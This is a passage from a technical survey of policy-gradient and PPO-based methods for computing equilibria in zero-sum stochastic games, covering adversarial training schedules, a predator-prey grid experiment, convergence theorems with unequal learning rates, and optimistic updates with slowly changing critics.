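The refresh interval affects how far a policy can move. PPO uses its old policy both to correct for older data and to limit how far the new policy moves. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated these two uses and ran experiments on the 16 Procgen video games with deliberately stale data. When one old policy served both purposes, even slightly stale data hurt performance. When the policy that had collected the data was used only for the correction, and a recent policy limited the updates, performance barely suffered until the data were about eight training rounds old. They conclude that the limit depends on the age of the policy that sets it, whether or not that policy collected the data.

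A younger reference allows larger changes per round. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, tested this with a single learner on simulated robots. When the reference was on average eight gradient steps old, performance levelled off too low at every learning rate they tried. When they switched to an older reference, learning resumed immediately. They attribute the plateau to a policy that repeatedly overshoots a good solution because its steps are too large for the noise in the data.

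Wang and Klabjan's snapshots are on average about five gradient steps old. This comparison is a reason to test the interval for f, whose steps should be small. It doesn't show that an interval of 10 is too short, because the two set-ups differ in batch size and probably in clip width, and the adversary is supposed to move fast.

### How far ahead the adversary gets

In addition to the 9-to-1 ratio, the adversary trains alone for the first 5,000 of every 50,000 iterations, a practice that Wang and Klabjan adapted from the training of generative adversarial networks. In total, g makes about 45,500 updates in every 50,000 iterations and f about 4,500. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that step length depends mainly on the learning rate. The adversary's learning rate is three times that of f, so it can travel about 30 times as far through its parameter space in the same period. The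 matching-pennies example uses k = 30 for this reason, although two networks with thousands of weights may not behave like the two numbers in that example.

Methods for training robust controllers alternate in a similar way. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains a controller for a block of updates while holding the adversary fixed, then does the reverse. One set-up in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the adversary three updates for each controller update, at equal learning rates. This is a much smaller advantage than in the pursuit game.

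According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), an adversary that changes too quickly can destabilise training, while a controller that trains too long against a fixed adversary overfits to it and starts to oscillate. Wang and Klabjan's schedule mainly guards against overfitting, since f takes only about ten small steps before the adversary responds.

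The solver needs a lot of computation. In 100,000 iterations, it simulates 64 million steps of play but updates f only about 9,000 times, and it must then do the same for the other player.

### A worst-case value without local maxima

Wang and Klabjan support the method with a proposition about f's worst-case value, averaged over all N states:

F(f) = min over g of (1/N) Σ V(s; f, g), summing over s

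They prove that every local maximum of F is global, so if no small change to f raises F, then f already guarantees the game value and is an equilibrium policy. This is not obvious, because V is generally not concave in f's probabilities when the game has several states.

The proof first adds an artificial starting state, which has zero reward and leads to every real state with equal probability. This turns the average over states into the value of one state and ensures that play can reach all the others. With f fixed, choosing g is an ordinary single-agent problem, which always has a deterministic solution. F is therefore the minimum of finitely many smooth functions, one for each deterministic g. A small enough change to f cannot turn a strictly worse g into a best response, so F near the current f depends only on the current best responses.

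Now suppose f is a local maximum. In each state, no shift of probability between f's actions can gain against all of g's best responses at once, since such a shift would raise F. By a standard result about linear inequalities, there is then some weighted mix of those best responses against which no shift gains. Combining the mixes from every state gives a full policy for g. This policy uses only best-response actions, so it is a best response to f, and f is a best response to it because no shift gains. The two policies form an equilibrium, so f guarantees the game value, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

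The one-state game from the first section shows why the mix is needed. Player 1's guaranteed return rises with the probability of Top until that probability reaches 0.089, then falls. At the peak, Left and Right are both best responses for player 2. The slope of player 1's return there is 6.15 against Left and −0.12 against Right, so player 1 could gain against either response alone by changing the probability of Top. Top and Bottom give player 1 the same return only when player 2 plays Left with probability 0.089, which is player 2's equilibrium policy.

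Suppose that player 1 takes gradient steps of fixed size 0.01 against one exact best response at a time. From just below the peak, one step moves the probability of Top to about 0.15. Player 1 then takes about 50 steps to drift back, and then jumps again. This does little harm in this game, where the guaranteed return only dips from 0.990 to 0.983. But a gradient against a single best response does not vanish at the equilibrium, so f will settle there only if the steps shrink or there are several adversaries. Wang and Klabjan acknowledge that their analysis requires gradients against all best responses, and they leave using several adversaries to future work.

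The proposition assumes that f is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, and that g is an exact best response. Neural networks can have local maxima that a table lacks, because their weights affect many states at once. The proof also does not establish that PPO's clipped steps increase F, or how quickly.

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, analyse a similar method in which each player takes gradient steps against an exact best response. They prove that each step follows a generalised gradient of the worst-case value, which is defined even at kinks like the one above. For policies in general, including neural networks, this guarantees at most a local maximum. For tabular policies in a Markov game where play reaches every state, they find that the method can stop only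 at an equilibrium, in agreement with Wang and Klabjan.

For finite games with hidden information, Lockhart and colleagues also bound the time needed. One tabular version of their method uses steps that shrink like 1/√t and weights action values by the opponent's probability of reaching each situation. The best of its first T policies then has an exploitability of order 1/√T at most, though that policy may not be the last. The method computes exact best responses, which makes the best policy easy to identify but limits the method to small games. Other proofs replace the exact best response with an adversary that learns at a faster rate.

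### Predators and prey on a grid

Wang and Klabjan tested the solver on a chase between two predators and two prey on a 5×5 grid. At each step, every animal moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. One player controls both predators and the other both prey, so each has 25 joint actions, and the four positions give 25⁴ = 390,625 states. The players move simultaneously and see the whole grid. The game never ends, and γ is 0.9. This is a discounted stochastic game in Shapley's sense, unlike the hidden-information games in which Fan and Farina measured clip widths.

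The reward depends on whichever prey is farther from its nearest predator. If the nearest predator is 5 cells from one prey and 3 cells from the other, the predators receive −5 and the prey 5. Two predators that chase the same prey therefore do badly. The networks have two layers of 256 units. Their inputs include the raw coordinates and the offsets between each predator and each prey. Adding the offsets made training faster.

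During training, Wang and Klabjan tracked three returns: the learned predators against the learned prey, the learned predators against their trained adversary, and the learned prey against their trained adversary. At an exact equilibrium with exact best responses, all three would be equal. The policies performed well within the first 100,000 iterations, and the remaining gap between the returns was small, though the paper shows it only in a plot. In sample games, the predators split up to cover both prey.

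The paper also compares the solver with an older method for finding equilibria. Two other algorithms were unsuitable for the comparison. One, by Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, depends on the sum of the players' returns, which is always zero in these games, so it produces no gradient. The other, by Akchurina, was hard to extend to neural networks.

The remaining benchmark treats equilibrium as a constrained optimisation problem. It seeks two policies and an upper bound on each player's value in every state. It minimises the sum of these bounds, subject to the constraint that no action gives a player more than that player's bound. The sum is zero exactly at equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan made this method practical for large games by using networks, checking the constraints on samples and adding a fixed penalty for violations. They trained it for 500,000 iterations. The table gives the predators'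 average return over 64 games from random starting positions.

| Predators | Prey | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO solver | PPO solver | −20.3 | −44.7 |
| Benchmark | PPO solver | −21.2 | −87.4 |
| Random | PPO solver | −41.1 | −94.2 |
| PPO solver | Benchmark | −20.0 | −42.2 |
| PPO solver | Random | −14.9 | −31.8 |

On the small grid, the two methods perform about equally well, and the differences of 0.9 and 0.3 could easily be noise in averages over 64 games. On the large grid, which has 100 million states, the benchmark's predators do little better than random ones, while its prey come within about 6% of the solver's. So the solver performed much better on the larger game, but the only trained method it was compared with had largely failed to produce good predators. Wang and Klabjan had adapted that benchmark themselves from a method designed for small games.

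Head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an actor-critic policy for Leduc poker, a small hidden-information game. The policy lost by only 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium policy, but exact best responses to it gained 4.78, summed over the two players.

### How much the small gap proves

The gap between the three returns is better evidence than the table because it measures what trained adversaries can gain, but it is only a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested trained adversaries in games where they could compute exploitability exactly. In Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, their neural-network adversaries achieved between 86% and 97% of the exact value. Against a policy that always calls in a larger poker game, they achieved only 69%, even though few policies are simpler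 to exploit. These adversaries also searched ahead with access to the opponent's policy, which Wang and Klabjan's adversaries did not do.

A further weakness is that the evaluation tests f against g, the same adversary it trained against, so f has had thousands of updates in which to learn to exploit g's mistakes. The long blocks of adversary-only training reduce this problem because g can adapt while f is fixed, but training a new adversary from scratch against the frozen policy would be a stricter test.

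The estimate also leaves out rewards after step 10. Wang and Klabjan average the discounted rewards over a 10-step window, and at γ = 0.9 the later steps carry about a third of the total weight. Training doesn't have this problem, because the value network estimates the later rewards. If an adversary's advantage were the same at every step, the measured gap would be about a third too small. In a chase, the advantage may well grow as one side gets out of position, and the window would then miss more than a third of it.

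The success of the reward inference adds little independent evidence that the solver finds equilibria. The inferred reward function had a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.68 with the true one, against at most 0.28 for two older methods. But Wang and Klabjan produced the demonstrations by adding random errors to the solver's policies, and then used those same policies as the standard of equilibrium play, so any weakness in the solver's equilibria would affect both the demonstrations and the standard. The experiment does show that the solver is good enough to be useful inside the larger procedure.

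All the evidence comes from one game at two sizes, and the solver and its rival perform almost equally well at the smaller size. It is also unclear how much players need to randomise in the chase. If nearly deterministic strategies are close to optimal for both pursuit and escape, the game lacks much of the difficulty that matching pennies exposes.

Wang and Klabjan did not remove or vary any of these design choices. They ran no version with unclipped updates, a single value network, a different refresh interval or equal training for both players. The unequal training schedule has the best theoretical motivation, since the proposition concerns play against best responses. The experiment shows that the combination can work, but not whether the clip, the second critic or the refresh interval helped.

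### Later relatives

No one seems to have replicated the pursuit experiment. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper on inferring rewards from several players, builds on a different solution concept. The alternating scheme is more common in robust control. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training an agent and training an adversary that distorts the agent's observations, and can update both with PPO. *UACER* (2025) applies the alternating scheme to discounted zero-sum Markov games and gives the protagonist several critics.

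These methods are mainly meant to produce a controller that withstands disturbances, so they provide little evidence about whether both players reach equilibrium. They also have convergence problems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that this kind of training can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

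Two later methods are closer in purpose. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, also train an exploiter alongside the main agent in zero-sum Markov games. The main agent learns action values and solves for an equilibrium in each state, and the exploiter guides the main agent's exploration. *ApproxED* (2023) addresses the problem of multiple best responses. It lowers an estimate of exploitability directly, and one of its two versions trains an ensemble of best responses instead of a single adversary. Both versions outperformed earlier methods in a range of continuous games.

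## Independent policy gradients with unequal learning rates

Wang and Klabjan's proposition about the worst-case value assumes an adversary that always plays an exact best response. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that adversary with a second gradient learner. They proved that two players can approach equilibrium by policy gradient in finite, fully observed stochastic games if one learns much more slowly than the other. The players learn from sampled episodes without knowing the rules, and each sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but never the opponent's actions.

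Anne Condon had found a similar asymmetry in 1990, in games where only one player acts in each state. Play could cycle if both players best-responded in every round or both ran policy iteration, but it converged if one ran policy iteration while the other best-responded.

### The algorithm

The game stops after each step with probability at least ζ, which corresponds to 1 − γ in a discounted game. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the starting state comes from a fixed distribution ρ. Each policy is a table of action probabilities. Below, player 1 is the slow learner and player 2 is the fast one, but the theorem also holds with the roles reversed.

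In each episode, both players follow their tables most of the time and act uniformly at random with a small probability, e₁ or e₂. When the episode ends, each player forms the REINFORCE estimate of its own gradient:

ĝ = (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each player then takes one step of size η₁ or η₂ and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. The method uses the total reward of the episode in place of the advantage, so it has no critic. It also does no clipping. Daskalakis and colleagues left actor-critic versions to future work.

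The random exploration keeps the gradient noise finite. The gradient of log π contains a factor of 1/π, so the estimate is very large when a player chooses a rare action. With exploration rate e and A actions, the variance of the estimate is at most 24A²/(eζ⁴).

Let ε now be the target accuracy rather than PPO's clip width. Up to factors that depend on the game, the theorem prescribes:

| | Slow player | Fast player |
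|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | ε^10.5 | ε^6 |
| Exploration rate | ε | ε^2 |

At ε = 0.1, the fast player's learning rate is about 30,000 times the slow player's. The number of episodes needed is at most of order

A^10.75 · S^1.25 · C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · ζ^48.5)

where S is the number of states, A is the larger of the two players' action counts and C is a mismatch coefficient, explained below. Halving ε multiplies this bound by almost 6,000. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents and expected that others could improve them.

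### Which policies the theorem covers

Let F(μ) be the worst-case value of player 1's policy μ, as in the previous section but with starting states from ρ, and let V* be the game value. If μᵢ is player 1's policy in episode i, the theorem guarantees that

E[ (1/N) Σ (V* − F(μᵢ)) ] ≤ ε

Every term in the sum is nonnegative, so a policy picked at random from the run falls short of the game value by at most ε in expectation, and on average at most a tenth of the policies fall short by more than 10ε. Equal learning rates cannot guarantee this even in matching pennies, where every policy in the run can stay far from equilibrium.

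The last policy could still be one of the bad ones. The best policy in the run has a worst-case value at least as good as the average over the run, but the players cannot identify that policy without estimating worst-case values. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the average policy, because its guarantee is for the average of the individual policies' worst-case values. The averaging argument for matrix games generally does not carry over to stochastic games.

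The theorem also doesn't cover the fast player's policy. As in Wang and Klabjan's method, finding that player's equilibrium policy requires a second run with the roles reversed. The players must agree in advance on who learns slowly, so they are not fully independent.

### Gradient domination

Gradient methods stop making progress where the gradient is small. This is harmless for a concave payoff, because a small gradient means little is left to gain. But the value of a stochastic game is generally not concave in player 1's policy, even against a fixed opponent.

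The one-state game from the first section shows the problem. If player 2 plays Left a quarter of the time, player 1 earns 0.968 by never playing Top and 1.538 by always playing it, a gain of 0.571. But the slope when player 1 never plays Top is only 0.239, so a straight-line prediction from there would give a gain of 0.239.

In this game, the true gain is at most 10 times the predicted gain. It equals the predicted gain multiplied by the probability that a round ends the game under the old policy and divided by the same probability under the new one. Discounting counts here as a 10% chance of stopping, so both probabilities lie between 0.1 and 1 and their ratio can't exceed 10. Here the ratio is 0.775/0.325, or about 2.4. A slope close to zero therefore still means that player 1 has little to gain.

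This property is called gradient domination. Daskalakis and colleagues prove it for each player in any game of this kind:

gain from a best response ≤ (C/ζ) × largest gain that the gradient predicts + an exploration term

The exploration term shrinks to zero as the player's exploration rate does. In the one-state game, C is 1 and ζ is 0.1, which gives the factor of 10.

### The mismatch coefficient

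With several states, the gradient can also be small because play rarely reaches the states where the policy is bad. The gain from switching to a best response sums the advantages in each state, weighted by how often *the best response* would visit that state. The gradient weights the same advantages by how often *the current policy* visits each state.

Random starting states limit the problem, because each state is visited at least as often as games start there. The mismatch coefficient C compares how often a player using a best response visits a state with how often games start there. If 1% of games start in some state and the player spends 30% of the time there, the ratio for that state is 30. C is the largest such ratio over all states, all opponent policies and both players. When an opponent's policy allows several best responses, C uses the one whose largest ratio is smallest. *On the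 Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses the corresponding ratio for a single learner.

The bound on the number of episodes grows as C^17.5, so doubling the coefficient C multiplies the bound by about 185,000. If the best responses visit a state in which no game starts, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If each game starts in a uniformly random state, C is at most the number of states, which is 390,625 in the small version of the pursuit game.

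Earlier analyses often required a bounded ratio for every pair of policies, whereas C involves only best responses. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which C is finite but the older coefficient is infinite, because no game starts in one of the states and play can reach it only if both players choose actions that no best response uses. Nash V-learning, which other researchers developed at about the same time, avoids mismatch coefficients and needs far fewer samples, but the policies it learns depend on the history of play as well as the current state.

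### Why the learning rates are so far apart

Suppose first that the fast player always best-responds. The slow player then takes noisy gradient steps on F. F can have a kink at its maximum, as the previous section showed, so the proof tracks a smoothed version of F called the Moreau envelope. Its value at μ is the maximum over μ′ of F(μ′) minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between μ′ and μ. Where the envelope's gradient is small, F is nearly flat at some policy close to μ. The proof takes this measure of flatness from *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019), which analysed unequal learning rates when the fast player's problem is concave.

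Gradient domination then implies that a policy at which F is nearly stationary guarantees a payoff close to the game value. This is a quantitative form of Wang and Klabjan's result that F has no suboptimal local maxima.

A fast player that learns by gradient steps lags behind the best response. Each of its steps recovers some of the lost value, while each step by the slow player shifts the target by an amount proportional to η₁. Over a long run, the fast player's average loss from not best-responding is of order

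√(η₁/η₂) + √η₂

The first term comes from the slow player's movement and the second from noise in the fast player's gradients. Accuracy ε requires the envelope's gradient to be about ε. Since the loss bounds the square of that gradient, both terms must be about ε², which requires η₂ to be of order ε^4 and η₁ of order ε^8. The slow player then needs about 1/(ε²η₁), or ε^-10, steps to reach a good policy.

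Exploration accounts for the rest. The fast player's random moves add an error of order √e₂, so e₂ must be about ε². Exploring this rarely makes the gradients noisier, so the learning rates must fall to ε^6 and ε^10.5, and the number of episodes rises to ε^-12.5.

The fast player's policy earns nearly as much as a best response, but it need not be close to one. In matching pennies, for example, when player 1 (the slow player) plays heads with probability near one half, all of player 2's policies earn almost the same payoff, so player 2 could be playing any of them. This is why the guarantee covers only the slow player.

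### Regularisation and the last policy

*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) added an entropy bonus to both players' objectives and reduced it during training. With the bonus, each player has a single best response and the regularised game has a single equilibrium. At step k, the bonus is proportional to k^(-1/3) and the slow player's learning rate to k^(-2/3), while the fast player's learning rate stays constant. The error of the *last* policies then shrinks like k^(-1/3), so reaching accuracy ε takes about ε^-3 steps. The ratio between the learning rates grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε^4.5 in the earlier theorem.

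The improvement requires stronger assumptions. Zeng and colleagues use exact gradients, which require knowledge of the game, and assume that every action has at least some fixed positive probability at equilibrium, however weak the bonus becomes. They call the second assumption restrictive and suspect it is unnecessary, because the method also converged in a simulated game with a deterministic equilibrium.

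The bound again gives a guarantee only for the slow player's policy. It limits how far the slow player's worst-case value in the original game falls short of the game value, and how much the fast player could gain in that game against the slow player's current policy. In matching pennies, both quantities are zero when the slow player shows heads and tails with equal probability and the fast player always shows heads, even though always showing heads is not an equilibrium policy.

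In a simulated game with two states and two actions per player, Zeng and colleagues set the fast learning rate to ten times the slow one. The policies oscillated at first, then converged smoothly after about 10,000 of the 50,000 steps. Without the entropy bonus, the policies did not converge, but their running average did, more slowly than the regularised method. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) still listed as an open question whether this kind of method can achieve a better rate than k^(-1/3).

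### Zero-sum convex Markov games

In an ordinary stochastic game, a player's payoff is a sum of rewards, so it is linear in how often the player visits each state and takes each action there. A convex Markov game allows payoffs that are nonlinear in these frequencies, such as a bonus for spreading visits over many states. Such a payoff does not split into rewards for separate steps, so a critic has no value function to learn and Shapley's operator does not apply.

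Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* that policy gradients can nevertheless find equilibria in the zero-sum case. Against a fixed opponent, each player's payoff is concave in the visit frequencies but not in the policy. This hidden concavity again yields gradient domination.

Their method penalises one player for the sum of its squared visit frequencies, which makes that player's best response unique and prevents it from jumping. In matching pennies, for example, a penalty of τy²/2 makes player 2's best response to x equal to −x/τ, limited to the range from −1 to 1. This response changes gradually with x instead of flipping when player 1 passes even odds, so a gradient learner can follow it more easily.

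One version of the algorithm runs an inner loop of updates for one player before each update of the other, and needs about ε^-5.5 iterations. The other version alternates single updates and needs about ε^-6 iterations. Each iteration uses a batch of games, so these figures can't be compared directly with episode counts. Both versions return the best pair of policies from the run, and the guarantee covers both players. A guarantee for the last pair of policies requires payoffs that are strongly concave in the visit frequencies, which ordinary stochastic games don't have unless both players have a penalty.

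Kalogiannis and colleagues recommend that practitioners use regularisation, alternating updates and very different step sizes. But their experiments, in repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra useless action, gave both players the same step size of 0.1. Exploitability fell but stayed slightly above zero because of the regularisation penalty. It fell more steadily when the inner loop had more updates. The experiments therefore support giving one player more updates, but they did not test unequal step sizes.

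### Two meanings of "two-timescale"

In some papers, the fast and slow quantities belong to the same player. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) treats the two players identically, giving each quickly changing value estimates and a slowly changing copy of them that determines its policy. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) also has both players run the same algorithm, with slowly changing values, and proves a bound for the policies in use at every step. The proof assumes that play reaches every state within a bounded expected time, whatever the policies.

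| Result | Work for accuracy ε | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | ε^-12.5 episodes | slow player, random policy from the run |
| Zeng and colleagues | ε^-3 exact gradient steps | slow player, last policy |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues, alternating | ε^-6 iterations | both players, best pair |
| Zhang | ε^-4 steps of play | both players, last pair |

Unequal rates between players do not always help. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin and Cetiner, 2021) studies learned action values combined with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's past behaviour. It proves convergence when the discount factor is below the product of the ratios between the players' step sizes. At γ = 0.9, this condition allows the step sizes to differ only slightly. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary,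 but it shows that the argument for unequal rates is specific to gradient play.

The positive results also depend on the game being zero-sum. For general discounted games, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves under a complexity assumption that no polynomial-time independent learning method can reach high accuracy, even for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

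### Learning rates in theory and in practice

The learning rates in the 2021 theorem are too small to use in practice. At ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the factors in ε and ζ alone make the slow player's learning rate about 10^-55, so ordinary computer arithmetic would round away each update. The bound on the number of episodes would be at least of order 10^61.

These figures come from a worst-case proof, and much smaller ratios can suffice. In matching pennies with exact gradients, a ratio of 100 limits the slow player's loss to 0.1, while the theorem's ε^-4.5 gives a ratio of about 30,000 for the same loss. Results on general two-player optimisation also suggest that moderate ratios can work. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proved that a finite ratio is enough for convergence to such an equilibrium from nearby starting points,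 and found that the ratio had a large effect on the training of image generators.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022) worked out how large the ratio of learning rates must be in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*. The required ratio depends on κ, the steepest curvature in the problem divided by the weakest curvature of the fast player's objective. Earlier theory used a ratio of order κ², but they proved that order κ is enough near a solution, and that some problems diverge at any ratio below κ. Yet they trained image generators successfully with equal learning rates.

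Their diverging example may have little bearing on stochastic games. It requires the slow player's payoff against a fixed opponent to curve upward at the solution, so that the slow player stays there only if the fast player responds quickly. At an equilibrium where player 1 uses every action, all of player 1's policies earn the same against player 2's equilibrium policy. Player 1's payoff is then flat, and the example does not apply.

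The theorem is therefore more informative about the direction of the effect than about its size. It explains why the main policy should benefit from a schedule like Wang and Klabjan's, which updates the adversary nine times for each update of the main policy. It does not show that nine updates are enough, and it does not cover neural networks or PPO.

With PPO, raising one player's learning rate may also be a poor way to make it faster, because clipping can limit how far the policy moves on each batch. Under the fully optimised clipped updates worked out for matching pennies, a player with a clip width of 0.2 needs seven batches to go from always tails to always heads, whatever its learning rate. Giving the fast player more batches avoids this limit.

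## Optimistic updates with a slowly changing critic

Unequal learning rates leave the fast player's policy without a guarantee. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, instead gave both players the same learning rate and made the critic change more and more slowly. They proved that both players' latest policies converge to equilibrium in finite, fully observed discounted games. As the critic slows, the game in each state comes to resemble a fixed matrix game, where each player can stop the policies from circling by correcting its gradient steps with the previous gradient.

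### One iteration of the algorithm

The critic is a table with one value for each state, starting at zero. In iteration t, each state has the payoff matrix Q_t from Shapley's operator, using the critic's previous values V_{t−1} to estimate the next states' values.

Let g_t be the expected payoffs of player 1's actions in this matrix against player 2's current policy. Player 1 keeps a base policy and moves it by ηg_t. The policy for the next iteration is the new base policy plus another ηg_t, which serves as a forecast of the next gradient. As long as no probability hits zero, the two moves combine into

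μ_{t+1} = μ_t + η(2g_t − g_{t−1})

Player 2 does the same with the sign reversed. This rule is called optimistic gradient descent-ascent. If ρ_t(s) is the expected payoff of the two current policies in the matrix, the critic then moves by

V_t(s) = (1 − α_t)V_{t−1}(s) + α_t ρ_t(s), with α_t = (H+1)/(H+t) and H = 2/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, H is 20, and the critic's step size falls from 1 in the first iteration to 0.175 at t = 100 and 0.021 at t = 1,000, while the players' step size η stays constant. The critic is a weighted average of past payoffs, and as its step size shrinks, the weight spreads over more iterations. After 1,000 iterations, about half the weight is on payoffs from the last 33.

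The constant H keeps the critic from slowing down too soon. If the players always solved the current matrix games exactly, each iteration would multiply the critic's error by at most 1 − α_t(1−γ). With the simpler choice α_t = 1/t and γ = 0.9, the resulting error bound falls only as t^-0.1, so reducing it tenfold takes 10^10 times as many iterations. With H = 20, it falls as t^-2.1, and the same reduction takes about three times as many.

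The two players can share one critic. The proof also holds if each player keeps its own, provided that both critics estimate the current payoffs accurately.

### Why optimism damps the circling

In matching pennies, a plain gradient step changes player 1's bias x by ηy, where y is player 2's bias. The optimistic step adds η(y_t − y_{t−1}), so player 1 also responds to the change in player 2's bias. Since y changes by about −ηx per step, the added term is about −η²x, which moves x slightly towards its equilibrium value of 0.

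Plain steps multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². The pull removes about 2η², and after the first few steps the exact factor is

(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) / 2 ≈ 1 − η²

With optimistic updates at η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for plain gradient steps. At η = 0.3, it is 0.006 times its starting value, while a pull of 0.1 towards even odds did not prevent divergence at that step size.

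For small steps, optimism shrinks the distance to equilibrium as fast as a pull of strength τ = η towards even odds would. But the optimistic correction depends on how fast the opponent is changing, so it disappears at any equilibrium and does not bias the players towards even odds when the equilibrium is elsewhere.

An earlier paper by the same four authors proved that the last policies converge in every matrix game if η is at most 1/8. The squared distance to equilibrium is at most a constant times (1 + η²C²)^-t, where C measures how steeply exploitability rises as the players move away from equilibrium and can be very small. Wei and colleagues chose gradient steps over the more common optimistic multiplicative weights because the guarantee for multiplicative weights required a unique equilibrium and the method had performed worse in experiments.

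### Why the critic has to slow down

An optimistic step works because the last gradient predicts the next one well. In a stochastic game, the gradient also changes when the critic changes the payoff matrix, and the players may then be updating toward an equilibrium that keeps changing.

In the one-state game from the first section, the local equilibrium can move abruptly as the critic's estimate changes. The state is worth 0.990 at equilibrium, and player 1 then plays Top 9% of the time. If the critic's estimate rises to 1.10, player 1 plays Top only about 1% of the time in the local matrix's equilibrium. At 1.12, player 1 should always play Top, because a repeat is then worth more than the prize of 1 for Bottom against Right. Players who take small gradient steps need many iterations to follow such a jump. Estimates in this range are plausible early in training, since the state is worth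 1.364 when both players act at random.

The proof tracks the squared distance D_t between the policies in a state and that state's equilibrium. Up to constants, one iteration gives

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + penalty − credit + η²‖Q_t − Q_{t−1}‖² + η‖Q_t − Q*‖

where Q* is the payoff matrix under the true game values. The penalty and the credit both measure how far the policies have just moved. With a small η, the credit outweighs the penalty, and what remains is at least proportional to the squared exploitability in the local game. In a matrix game the last two terms are zero, so the distance shrinks until the players reach an equilibrium.

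In a stochastic game, the critic must keep the last two terms small. The payoff matrix changes only when the critic changes, and the critic's changes are weighted sums of earlier changes in the policies, so the proof can use the credit from those earlier changes to offset ‖Q_t − Q_{t−1}‖². ‖Q_t − Q*‖ shrinks because Shapley's operator is a contraction, but only if the players have low regret against the current matrices. Low regret in turn requires the critic to change very little at each step. The proof resolves this circularity by letting α_t go to zero while η stays fixed.

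### A critic that jumps

The direct translation of policy iteration to games, which Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed in 1969, does the opposite. This naive policy iteration replaces the critic outright with the full value of the policies that solve the current matrix games. Winnicki and Srikant credit van der Wal with showing in 1978 that this need not converge. A game with one live state and γ = 0.75 is enough to make it cycle:

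| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | pays 3, state repeats | pays 6, state repeats with probability 1/3, otherwise game stops |
| **Bottom** | pays 2, state repeats | pays 1, state repeats |

Starting from a critic of zero, Top against Left solves the matrix game. Repeating that pair forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. With a critic of 12, the matrix becomes

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
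| **Top** | 12 | 9 |
| **Bottom** | 11 | 10 |

With the critic at 12, player 2 now prefers Right, because it may end the game and avoid large further losses. Player 1 responds with Bottom to keep the game going, but Bottom against Right gives a reward of only 1 per step, or 4 in total. With the critic at 4, the solution is Top against Left again, and the critic returns to 12. The estimates alternate between 12 and 4 forever, although the game value is 8, from Top against Right.

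Unlike the cycle in matching pennies, this one comes entirely from the size of the critic's jumps. Neither player needs to randomise, and both solve every matrix game perfectly. If the critic moved only halfway towards each new value, it would go from 12 to 8 and stay there. Wei and colleagues' critic also has a less extreme target, since ρ_t counts one step of reward and then uses the old estimate. With the matrix games solved exactly, that target is 10 when the critic is at 12 and 6 when it is at 4, and both are closer to 8 than 4 and 12 are.

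Winnicki and Srikant's extra applications of Shapley's operator break the cycle. Starting from 12, the first application gives 10 and the second gives 8.5. The solution of the matrix at 8.5 is Top against Right, so the critic's next value is 8. Their sufficient condition requires eight applications at this discount factor, but two are enough here.

Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method also converges, but it evaluates one player's new policy against a best response, which means solving a whole single-agent problem in every round. The naive version remains attractive because it takes little computation, and van der Wal found it faster in practice than repeatedly applying Shapley's operator.

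### The two theorems

Wei and colleagues' first theorem concerns the exploitability of the base policies, taken as the sum of the two players' gains in the worst state. With exact gradients, its average over T iterations is at most of order

S / (η(1−γ)²) · √(log T / T)

where S is the number of states. Their second theorem covers the last pair of base policies. Its squared distance from equilibrium, averaged over states, is at most of order

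S² / (η⁴C⁴(1−γ)⁴T)

Estimation errors add a term to each bound, and this term vanishes as the errors do. The second theorem gives a rate of 1/T rather than the exponential convergence of the matrix-game result, because the moving critic introduces extra terms.

If player 2 keeps to a fixed policy instead of learning, player 1 still converges to a best response. The proof treats player 2 as a learner with only one action, whose effects are the averages over the fixed policy, and then applies the same theorems.

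As with the earlier proof for unequal learning rates, the constants are far from practical. The theorems require

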